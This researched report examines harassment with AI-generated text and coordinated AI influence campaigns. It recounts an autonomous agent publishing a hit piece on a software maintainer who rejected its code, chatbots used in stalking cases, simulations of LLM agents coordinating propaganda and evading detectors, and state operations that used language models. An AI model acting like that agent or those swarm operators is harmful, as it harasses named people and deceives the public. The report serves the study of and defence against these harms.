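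A filter can still be useful if people make the final decision. Reviewers who read only the 3.2% of tweets that the best older filters scored highest would find about half of the hateful ones, and would read roughly 22 tweets for each one they found.

Moderation that relies on human reviewers needs many of them. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system for six languages and estimated that, with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, it would reduce users' exposure to hateful tweets by about a quarter. Reducing exposure in English by 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Twitter's record gives this view some support, since 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

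The estimate assumes that hateful posts still rank at the top of the list, as they did in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A post reworded to lower its score would rank lower, closer to the millions of harmless ones, and reviewers might never reach it unless they had another reason to look, such as a user's report or signs that the account was fake.

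## Who has been harassed with generated text, and how often does it happen?

Few cases are publicly known in which someone used a language model against a particular private individual. In some, the model wrote the abuse, while in others it only gave the harasser advice or encouragement. Nobody knows how many more cases there are, mainly because the target usually can't tell whether a model wrote a message.

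### An agent's attack on a software developer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make it run faster. Shambaugh turned it down because the account belonged to an AI agent. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

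The post ran to about 1,100 words and convinced some readers. In his own posts under the same title, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post rather than to his account. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented. It later admitted this and took the article down.

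Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He already knew that the post's author was an agent, so he did not have to worry about an obsessive stranger who might want to hurt him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had the time and skill to publish a reply the same day. Someone who thought a person had written the post might have fared much worse.

Harassment, as the term is used here, requires repeated or coordinated contact, so a single post does not qualify. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else, although the original post stayed online. But an agent that can research a named person and publish an attack on him could presumably do so every day.

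### Did a person order it?

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh analysed their story in a further post, and the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) preserves it. The operator claims to have set up the agent as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They told it to keep a blog and then mostly left it alone. When it reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without checking with them first.

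The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. They say that when the agent reported the backlash, they told it only to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator apologised only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

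The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a god of scientific programming and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when the line about not backing down appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it. He bases this partly on a log of the agent's public activity, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The agent also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.

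This makes it very likely that a model wrote the post, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone asked for it, because telling an agent to retaliate takes a few seconds and would leave no trace in a public log. The main evidence that nobody asked for it is the word of an anonymous person with good reason to play down their part. Even if that person is telling the truth, the operator gave the agent a blog and a combative character, and told it to deal with critics by itself.

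An agent's exact degree of autonomy affects how often personal attacks will happen, although Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the rest of us because such attacks have become easy to produce either way. If a person has to order each attack, the number depends on how many people want to hurt someone, but people with no grudge could also cause attacks if a carelessly configured agent can produce them by itself.

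### Cases that reached the courts

James Florence, a computer specialist from Massachusetts, spent 16 years stalking women he knew. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits that between about September 2023 and July 2024 he created at least three chatbots, on two platforms, that posed as one of the women. He gave them her name, picture, and details of her work and private life. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and suggest that the stranger come over.

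The chatbots could keep such conversations going without Florence having to impersonate the victim himself. They also harmed her through the people who read their messages, so she didn't have to read them herself. By August 2024 she had received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. It is impossible to say how many of these the chatbots caused, because Florence had also posted her name, pictures or other details on at least 15 websites.

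Most of Florence's cyberstalking campaign did not involve generated text. It began in 2008, long before the chatbots he used existed, and relied mainly on stolen photographs and fake nude images. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he used 62 accounts in all. The department describes chatbots only in connection with one victim. Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

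Generated text is more central to a lawsuit that an anonymous woman brought against OpenAI in April 2026. She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false reports, styled as clinical assessments, that portrayed her as abusive, dangerous and mentally unwell, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she argues in the complaint that without GPT-4o he could not have produced such long, authoritative-looking documents so fast or in such numbers.

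If this is accurate, the model may have done more harm by making the text read like a psychologist's report than by producing it quickly. Such a report may discredit its subject, especially with a client who barely knows her, whereas a page of insults tends to discredit the person who sends it. However, these are allegations, and a plaintiff suing a product's maker has to argue that the product made a difference.

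The man was arrested in January 2026, before the lawsuit. The Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports that the four felony counts against him included making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Four days after the woman sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether her claims were true.

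ChatGPT played a different part in two other stalking cases. In one, Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, harassed women he had mostly met at gyms. He went to their homes, published their private details and threatened violence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) states that he relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* adds that, according to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and it encouraged him to continue his podcast despite critics. Neither account describes the model writing the abuse, which Dadig delivered himself in posts, phone calls and recordings.

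The Whitehall Borough man pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking and interstate stalking in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking*, 2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

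Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he accepted a plea deal on charges that included death threats and cyberstalking, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). His use of the chatbot seems to have brought the case to light, and nothing in the report suggests that ChatGPT wrote messages to her.

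These prosecutions and the lawsuit include one proven case of harassment with generated text, Florence's, and one alleged case. A tally of "AI stalking cases" from headlines would be much longer, because it would probably include both men as well as cases about images, such as the one in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

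### What people who fight harassment had seen

People who work on abuse might notice a pattern before any case reaches court. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on five workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts from universities, companies and civil society. One workshop, with eight to ten participants, covered hate and harassment, and the others covered child safety, elections, scams and violent extremism. Each lasted six hours and took place at a Google office. Four of the five researchers work for Google, which makes generative models.

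The hate and harassment group's comments about new kinds of victim were about pictures. One participant had noticed a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, such as teachers and pupils, because anyone could now take a picture of them and alter it. Another pointed out that altering pictures used to require time and skill with photo-editing software.

The group was less specific about text. One participant complained that moderators could not keep up because generating harmful material had become much cheaper than hiring a troll farm (a business that pays people to post), and the material was easier to tailor to its target. Another had seen abusers experiment with chatbots and then move to open models once the commercial ones had more safeguards. These remarks suggest that people were trying to misuse language models, but they don't show how much generated abuse reached anyone.

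The same participant expected the methods of well-funded groups to spread to abusers who did not yet have the knowledge or money to copy them. A colleague replied that a lone attacker could already do so. Even in this small group, people seem to have disagreed about whether this kind of harassment had begun yet.

Participants across the five fields described an explosion in harmful content. One, who worked in child safety, mentioned reports rising by as much as a couple of hundred per cent a year, but the discussion in that field was largely about sexual images. The workshops also probably made participants think more about AI, since they included a 45-minute lesson on it and a discussion of how attackers might use it. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may have influenced what participants said, and that one group per field cannot represent the whole profession.

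The workshops also ended a year before an agent attacked Shambaugh, so the experts' accounts contain little information about agents of that kind. He says such agents became possible only weeks before the attack.

### Why nobody knows how common it is

A woman who finds a nude picture of herself that she never posed for knows that someone faked it, even if she can't tell which software they used. Text contains no such clue, so if the councillor from the swimming-pool example reads three hundred polite demands for her resignation, she can't tell from any single message whether a neighbour or a model wrote it.

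Harassment with generated text is hard to measure by surveying targets, because they cannot reliably say how much of the abuse a model wrote. Surveys can establish how many people have experienced abuse of any kind, and Kelley and colleagues cite research in which about 48% of people worldwide reported some form of online hate or harassment. A question about "AI-assisted abuse" that covered both pictures and text would mostly pick up pictures, because people can recognise those as generated.

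Suppose a survey covers 1,000 targets of harassment, 50 of whom have received generated messages, and half of those 50 realise it. If one in ten of the other 950 wrongly suspects a model, the survey will record 120 cases, 95 of them mistaken, and put the share at 12% instead of the true 5%. If none of them does, the estimate will be 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but researchers running a real survey would have no easy way to tell whether their estimate was too high or too low.

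Platforms can't easily count harassment written with generative models either. Meta's reports estimate how much bullying and harassment appears on Facebook, but they don't separate generated text from the rest. To do that, Meta would have to know where each message came from, and a harasser can generate messages elsewhere and paste them in. The company that runs the model sees the request but often not where the text ends up. If harassers run an open-weight model themselves, its developer doesn't see the request either. MJ Rathbun's operator reported switching between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

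Court records alone won't show a trend in harassment with generated text. Florence was convicted of cyberstalking, and the offense would have been the same if he had never used a chatbot. Someone has to read the documents one by one to find such cases.

The cases that become public are probably unusual. Shambaugh had the skill to investigate his attacker and an audience for what he found. Florence had been stalking women for years and left evidence on his own devices. A more ordinary harasser might ask a model for thirty unpleasant messages and send them from new accounts, and the target might block them and tell nobody. But press reports may exaggerate a chatbot's role in some known cases, because a famous chatbot attracts readers. The public record therefore can't support even a rough estimate of how many people have been harassed this way.

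People have expected such harassment for years. In an article from around 2023, a researcher at the Cyberbullying Research Center predicted that generative models would speed up pile-ons and false mass reports, but had not yet seen a news story about either. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still looking for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He linked to Shambaugh's story, asked whether anyone was collecting such cases, and wrote that he expected both deliberate and unintended ones to become more common (Matias, 2026).

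Apart from state campaigns against dissidents, none of the cases above is a pile-on like the councillor's. Such pile-ons may be rare, or their targets may have had no reason to suspect a model was involved.

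## Could AI agents run a coordinated campaign on their own?

A language model can write three hundred different messages to the councillor, but someone still has to run the three hundred accounts that send them. AI agents might run the accounts too. In simulations, agents with a shared goal promoted one another's posts without a person choosing their actions. These simulations can't show whether such a campaign would last on a real platform or change anyone's mind, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one outside a simulation.

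### Why repetition exposed older campaigns

Before language models, covert campaigns relied on simple bots, paid people or both. Bots were cheap, but they repeated themselves and were bad at conversation. Troll farm workers were more convincing but slow and expensive. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues point out in *IO Factory* (2026) that neither could easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period.

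Most campaigns therefore followed a simple script in which accounts posted at the same time, flooded the site with one hashtag, re-shared one another's posts, or replied as a group to someone influential. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues explain in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) that these tactics made an opinion look popular to both people and the software that recommends posts.

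The repetition also helped investigators spot coordination. If fifty supposed strangers post the same sentence within a minute, they are probably not acting independently. Software for detecting coordinated inauthentic behaviour generally relies on such improbable similarities between accounts.

Reaching people was another problem. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed troll farm, ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, but only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which recounts these findings, adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the campaign may not have failed entirely. An earlier version of the paper notes that field experiments have found modest changes in attitudes, if any.

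### What counts as an AI swarm

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove many of the old limits on cost and speed. Their paper, which appeared in *Science*, is a policy argument by 22 researchers and reports no new experiment. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content
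- adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses
- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

Suppose a swarm targeted the councillor. One account might pose as a parent who had chatted about swimming lessons for months, and another as a pensioner who cared about council tax. If the councillor answered a question about the pool's running costs, both accounts might switch to children's safety, each in its own style.

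Real campaigns may have only some of these properties. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree of each property, partly because agents may work alongside human strategists, influencers and specialists in local languages. A campaign uses AI as a tool when people set the strategy and edit the messages, even if agents do all the posting.

### False crowds and real targets

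Searching for copied sentences no longer works when every post is new, as Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst point out in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, an essay based on the *Science* paper. Accounts that also differ in slang and posting times are even harder to link to each other.

Varied text can also make a false crowd more convincing. Suppose a resident reads 40 comments about the councillor, 10 of them hostile. If one operator adds another 40 hostile comments in 40 different voices, the hostile share rises from 25% to about 63%, although at most one more person holds that view. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus, and expect it to influence people because we judge what is normal partly by what others appear to think. A crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently.

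A false crowd has no effect if nobody sees it, so the paper also covers how agents could infiltrate communities. They could map who follows whom, look for receptive communities, and win followers by fitting in. They could then test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to make it easy to harass politicians, journalists, academics, dissidents and the people around them. Thousands of fake personas could adapt their abuse to the target's replies while looking like a spontaneous public reaction. The target may have withdrawn from public life before investigators realise the crowd is fake.

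According to the paper, these harms depend on how platforms recommend posts and make money, and people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news. Jonas Kunst, one of the authors, says "We're not predicting outcomes" in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy*. Even exposing a swarm could do damage. If residents learned that some of the councillor's critics were fake, she or her supporters could dismiss the real ones as bots too.

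### Ten agents with a candidate to promote

Orlando and colleagues, some of them at the University of Southern California (USC), tested whether agents would coordinate in a small simulated version of X. Each run had 50 agents, all using Meta's Llama 3.3. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

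In each of 50 rounds, agents saw recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers gave the operators three different amounts of information:

- With the goal only, operators knew what to promote but not who else was promoting it.
- With named teammates, they also knew which accounts were on their side.
- With strategy rounds, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested tactics, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list of five.

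The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the results. They scored how similar posts were in meaning and how much pairs of operators overlapped in the posts they re-shared. Both scores are higher when the operators are more alike.

| Measure | Goal only | Named teammates | Strategy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
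| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling agents who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as holding strategy rounds. This fits the first two rows well. But hashtag use and the overlap in re-shares rose more steadily, so strategy rounds seem to have increased coordination on those two measures.

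However, the operators already sent 82% of their re-shares to one another when they were given only the goal. They may have found each other through the hashtag, since at first only operators' posts contained it. The extra coordination when teammates were named may not have come from the names alone. The paper's main text says the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says the instructions naming the teammates also included "explicit instructions for coordination".

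People still chose the campaign's goal and assigned agents to it. After that, nobody directed individual posts, and in the first two versions no agent led the others. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that agents can divide up and carry out simple promotion without a central planner. It is weaker evidence that they would invent a campaign, or manage one that had to avoid detection.

The operators did little to hide their coordination. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, and they mostly re-shared one another. A search for accounts that keep making the same point and promoting the same accounts might catch them even if a search for copied sentences didn't. Running every agent on the same model with nearly the same instructions probably made the posts more alike than those of a careful campaign would be.

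The campaign also had limited success with the ordinary agents. Coordination increased re-shares, but comments per post stayed at about 0.33 and the audience didn't become more diverse. Agents who already leaned towards the message adopted the hashtag much faster than those who leaned against it. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that using a hashtag doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with the campaign.

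Three runs per version are too few to establish small differences. Some comparisons look statistically strong because they count every pair of posts or agents, but pairs from the same run are not independent. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. In the same article, Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says autonomous campaigns are "already technically possible" but stresses that the study was only a simulation.

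### What happens once fake accounts have followers

The USC study shows how agents might work together, but provides little evidence about which tactics would do the most damage on a larger network. Truong, Lou and colleagues at Indiana University studied that question in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024). They ran a simulation with 10,006 accounts and their follower links from a real Twitter network, and added about 500 fake accounts. All the simulated accounts followed simple rules, and none used a language model.

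At each step, an account is equally likely to post something new or re-share a post from its feed, which holds the 15 most recent posts from accounts it follows. When it re-shares, its chance of choosing a particular post depends on the product of three numbers: how appealing the post is, how recent it is, and how often the followed accounts have shared it. For example, if the feed held only two posts, equally appealing and recent, and the followed accounts had shared one three times and the other once, the chances would be 75% and 25%.

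Every post also has a quality score from 0 to 1, representing qualities such as accuracy and originality. Genuine accounts usually post high-quality material, while everything from a fake account scores 0. The researchers averaged the quality of the posts in genuine accounts' feeds and divided this by the average in a simulation with no fake accounts. A result of 1 would mean the fake accounts had not lowered the average quality of those feeds.

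Truong and colleagues compared three main tactics:

- Infiltration raised the chance that a genuine account followed each fake one. When the chance reached 10%, relative quality fell to less than half.
- Flooding made fake accounts share each post many times. At 64 times the normal rate, relative quality fell to just under 70%.
- Deception made fake posts more appealing. When every fake post had the highest possible appeal, relative quality fell to about 70%.

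Adding either flooding or deception to 10% infiltration lowered relative quality to 40%, and adding both lowered it to 30%. Because quality does not affect sharing in this model, relative quality below 50% means that more than half of the posts in a typical feed originated with fake accounts.

At 10% infiltration, each genuine account has a 10% chance of following each of the 500 fakes, so it follows about 50 of them, as well as around 180 genuine accounts. Each fake would have about 1,000 followers, more than five times as many as the average genuine account. The researchers tested flooding and deception at 1% infiltration, where each genuine account followed only about five fakes, so the three tactics did not start from the same position. Even so, raising infiltration from 1% to 10% did more damage than combining maximum flooding with maximum deception at 1%.

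Fake accounts did more damage when they gained followers at random than when they targeted influential people. Posts aimed at influential accounts competed with one another in the same feeds and missed much of the network. This applies to campaigns meant to reach everyone. Someone trying only to turn one town against its councillor would have good reason to concentrate on that town.

### From simulated users to real people

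The Indiana simulation suggests that infiltration could be dangerous once fake accounts have a large audience, but it didn't test whether they could win one, because the researchers gave the accounts their followers. Filippo Menczer, who worked on both the simulation and the *Science* paper, argues in an article republished by Stuff that language models make winning followers much easier, because agents can talk to a sports fan about the latest game and to someone else about the news. This is plausible, but neither study tested it on people.

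The USC simulation made finding an audience easy in a different way. One in five accounts was an operator, and half of the recommended posts came from accounts the reader did not follow. On a real platform, a new account with no followers competes with millions of others and may get almost no attention.

Neither simulation included a platform that removed accounts, and users in the Indiana model could not block or unfollow them. Truong and colleagues defend the fixed network by arguing that people are slow to unfollow. But losing an account that took months to gain 1,000 followers would set a campaign back, and varied text doesn't hide every technical trace that a platform can use to link accounts.

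The simulated users may also respond very differently from people. In the Indiana model, they never form an opinion. In the USC study, a language model controlled the users, and it might repeat a hashtag that a bored or suspicious person would ignore.

Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the *Science* paper, have since built a larger simulation that does give its users opinions. They ran two experiments, each with 13 pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 simulated users, and one run in each pair also had 1,000 operators. A separate component guided the operators, so they did have central direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign in the first experiment raised average trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each. The campaign in the second lowered trust in public institutions by about 0.34 points.

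Olejnik and colleagues chose the formula that turned each post into a change of opinion. It multiplies ratings such as the post's persuasiveness and the user's trust in its source, and a language model supplies some of them. The results can show how a campaign would play out if the formula were right, but they can't confirm that the formula is right. The researchers state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

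These objections apply less to harassment, which needs neither followers nor a change of opinion. The accounts only have to last long enough for their messages to reach the councillor. None of the three simulations tested a harassment campaign.

### Would anyone notice a swarm?

Investigators haven't found many swarms, but Schroeder and colleagues say existing detectors could miss them because those detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. Marcus and colleagues add that platforms restrict the data that outside researchers would need. Menczer's team caught one network of more than a thousand AI-run accounts because some of them had posted a chatbot's refusals by mistake.

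This reply weakens the argument that swarms don't exist, but it isn't evidence that they do. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that at least one swarm is active. If investigators would find an active swarm 90% of the time, a fruitless search should lower your estimate to about 9%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 47%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, so we can conclude little from the lack of a clear case.

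The *Science* paper calls swarms an emerging threat, while Menczer believes people are already using such tactics. Marcus and colleagues mention a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 accounts on X that American authorities disrupted in 2024. The bot farm used AI and many false identities, but their account doesn't establish that the bots adapted in real time or needed little human oversight.

A swarm might still leave signs that current searches aren't designed to find. Menczer expects a shared aim to show up in the timing of posts, how accounts move through a network, and how a story develops. But detectors that look for these patterns might also flag real campaigners.

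### What Schroeder and colleagues propose

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect to prevent every swarm. They want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be found. Their proposals include:

- continuous monitoring for unlikely coordination, with public audits
- optional "AI shields" that let users label, hide or demote posts that probably come from a swarm
- simulated swarms for testing detectors
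- openly labelled defensive agents that answer verified manipulation, under independent oversight
- stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, including ways to verify someone who posts anonymously, and small subscription fees
- an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of researchers, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports
- no advertising revenue for swarm content, less weight for fake engagement in rankings, and audited figures on bot traffic
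- pressure on platforms that don't comply, such as removal from app stores or advertising markets
- prompt disclosure when a company flags an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a way to correct mistakes
- access to platform data for independent researchers, with privacy protections
- standard tests of how persuasive new AI models are, and campaigns that teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it.

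## What have real covert campaigns used language models for?

Real influence operations have used language models mostly for routine work, such as translating, editing, drafting posts and writing reports for superiors. People still choose the targets and set the strategy. Most of the generated social media posts that investigators have traced reached very few people, while articles placed in real news outlets reached more. Campaigns that harass particular people are harder to judge, because they can succeed without an audience.

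Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies ban accounts they link to covert campaigns and publish reports on some of the cases.

### The Breakout Scale

Both companies use the Brookings Institution's six-step Breakout Scale to describe how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
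|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities there, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, who repeat it or respond to it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

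The category reflects the furthest point an operation reached. One article on a regional news site can put a campaign in Category 4 even if hardly anyone read it. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or got hurt. If three hundred fake accounts wrote to the councillor on one platform and nobody else noticed, the campaign would be in Category 1, however frightened she was.

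### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the fullest account of a state campaign. The company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, the operations had 300 staff in the user's province, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the teams ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms.

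ChatGPT played a small part in this campaign. The user's reports describe AI as a routine tool for monitoring and profiling people, translating and writing. According to these reports, the teams mostly ran open-weight models on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the posts it traced did not appear to come from its own models. The campaign came to light because someone used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

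Much of the work was harassment. According to the user's reports, the operators:

- spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to make people think the dissident Jie Lijian had died
- posted abusive replies to another critic, Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he had written
- used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan user on X, who also received terrorist images in private messages
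- published personal information about more than 20 dissidents on a website
- posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

OpenAI could check some of these claims. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that obituaries and gravestones for Jie had circulated online that August. By November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors instead of him. The website also existed, and OpenAI had linked it to a Chinese campaign in 2024. The only evidence for the fake immigration officials is the user's own reports, which were meant for superiors who would want to hear of successes.

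It is also unclear how much of the harassment involved generated text. The fake obituary appeared in August 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 existed, but the user suggested that some of the false complaints included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. Hundreds of paid staff can harass a dissident without a language model, so in this case a state added models to a campaign it could already run. A smaller group might depend more on models.

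According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up altogether. OpenAI takes these claims seriously, partly because the online abuse came with physical and psychological pressure. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters online. But three of the targets, Hui, Li Ying and the pro-Taiwan user, were still active on X at the end of November 2025.

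The campaign did much worse with the public. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is probably more reliable than the boasts, because a report writer has little reason to understate it.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the draft plan, which included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and efforts to stir up anger about American tariffs.

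At the end of the month, the user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. The report included a hashtag that OpenAI then found on X, the blogging site Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. The memes and videos posted with the hashtag accused Takaichi of far-right connections.

Hardly anyone saw the posts OpenAI found. No YouTube video had more than four views, and most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no reactions. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. The user said platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI may have missed posts that reached more people before they were removed.

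The refusal probably made little difference. The operators already had a plan, staff and other models, but they lacked an audience. The refusal might have been a bigger obstacle for a group with fewer resources, but we can't tell from this case.

### Six posts from one prompt

Another case in the same report allows a rough comparison between accounts with and without an audience. It involves users linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food" because the users fed text to many accounts, including some with no declared connection to Rybar.

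One user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a post from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for a post from an account with more than 600,000 followers.

Since one model wrote all six posts at the same time, AI generation can't explain such a large gap. OpenAI infers that follower counts were probably the main reason. This fits the Indiana simulation, in which fake accounts did far more damage once they had a large following. It also suggests that a campaign can't gain reach simply by generating more text.

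However, six posts are too few to prove that the wording made no difference. Nobody assigned the posts to accounts at random, so the largest account might have got the best one. Follower counts also don't explain the whole gap, because the most-seen post had roughly 25 views for every 100 followers and the least-seen had about 7. The larger account's followers may have been more active, or X's recommendation system may have shown its post to more strangers.

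There were also no human-written posts to compare with, so the six posts can't show whether generated text did better or worse than a person's would have. A view doesn't mean the viewer believed the post.

OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category 3. The same user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients and to edit a proposal for interfering in an election, apparently in Africa. Some of the plans involved recruiting local agents and organising large events, and the most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of this was carried out. If these prices are typical, writing the posts would be a small share of the cost of a serious campaign.

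### Two groups writing about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of users who were probably in China. One group, probably staff at a private company that worked for provincial governments, posed as Americans from many backgrounds and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills.

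They also wanted short insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, whom the "cyber special operations" had attacked earlier. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

The other group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the group's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism. The group also generated batches of comments to harass Chinese dissidents, so ChatGPT apparently did not refuse every such request.

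OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond either group's own activity. It put the tariff group in Category 1 and gave the data-centre group no category of its own. Both groups used an American model to attack American technology policy even though Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI does not know why.

OpenAI had a reason to publicise two campaigns that hardly anyone saw, and perhaps to stress what they revealed about China's intentions. It relies on data centres, and accounts connected to the tariff group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The company had no obvious reason to understate the campaigns' reach.

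### Articles in real news outlets

Campaigns have spread further when a real publication carried their material. The February report includes two examples, both at the low end of Category 4. In one, users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Their Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of their articles.

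In the other operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote about African politics. Most of its Facebook pages had almost no followers, but many of its articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

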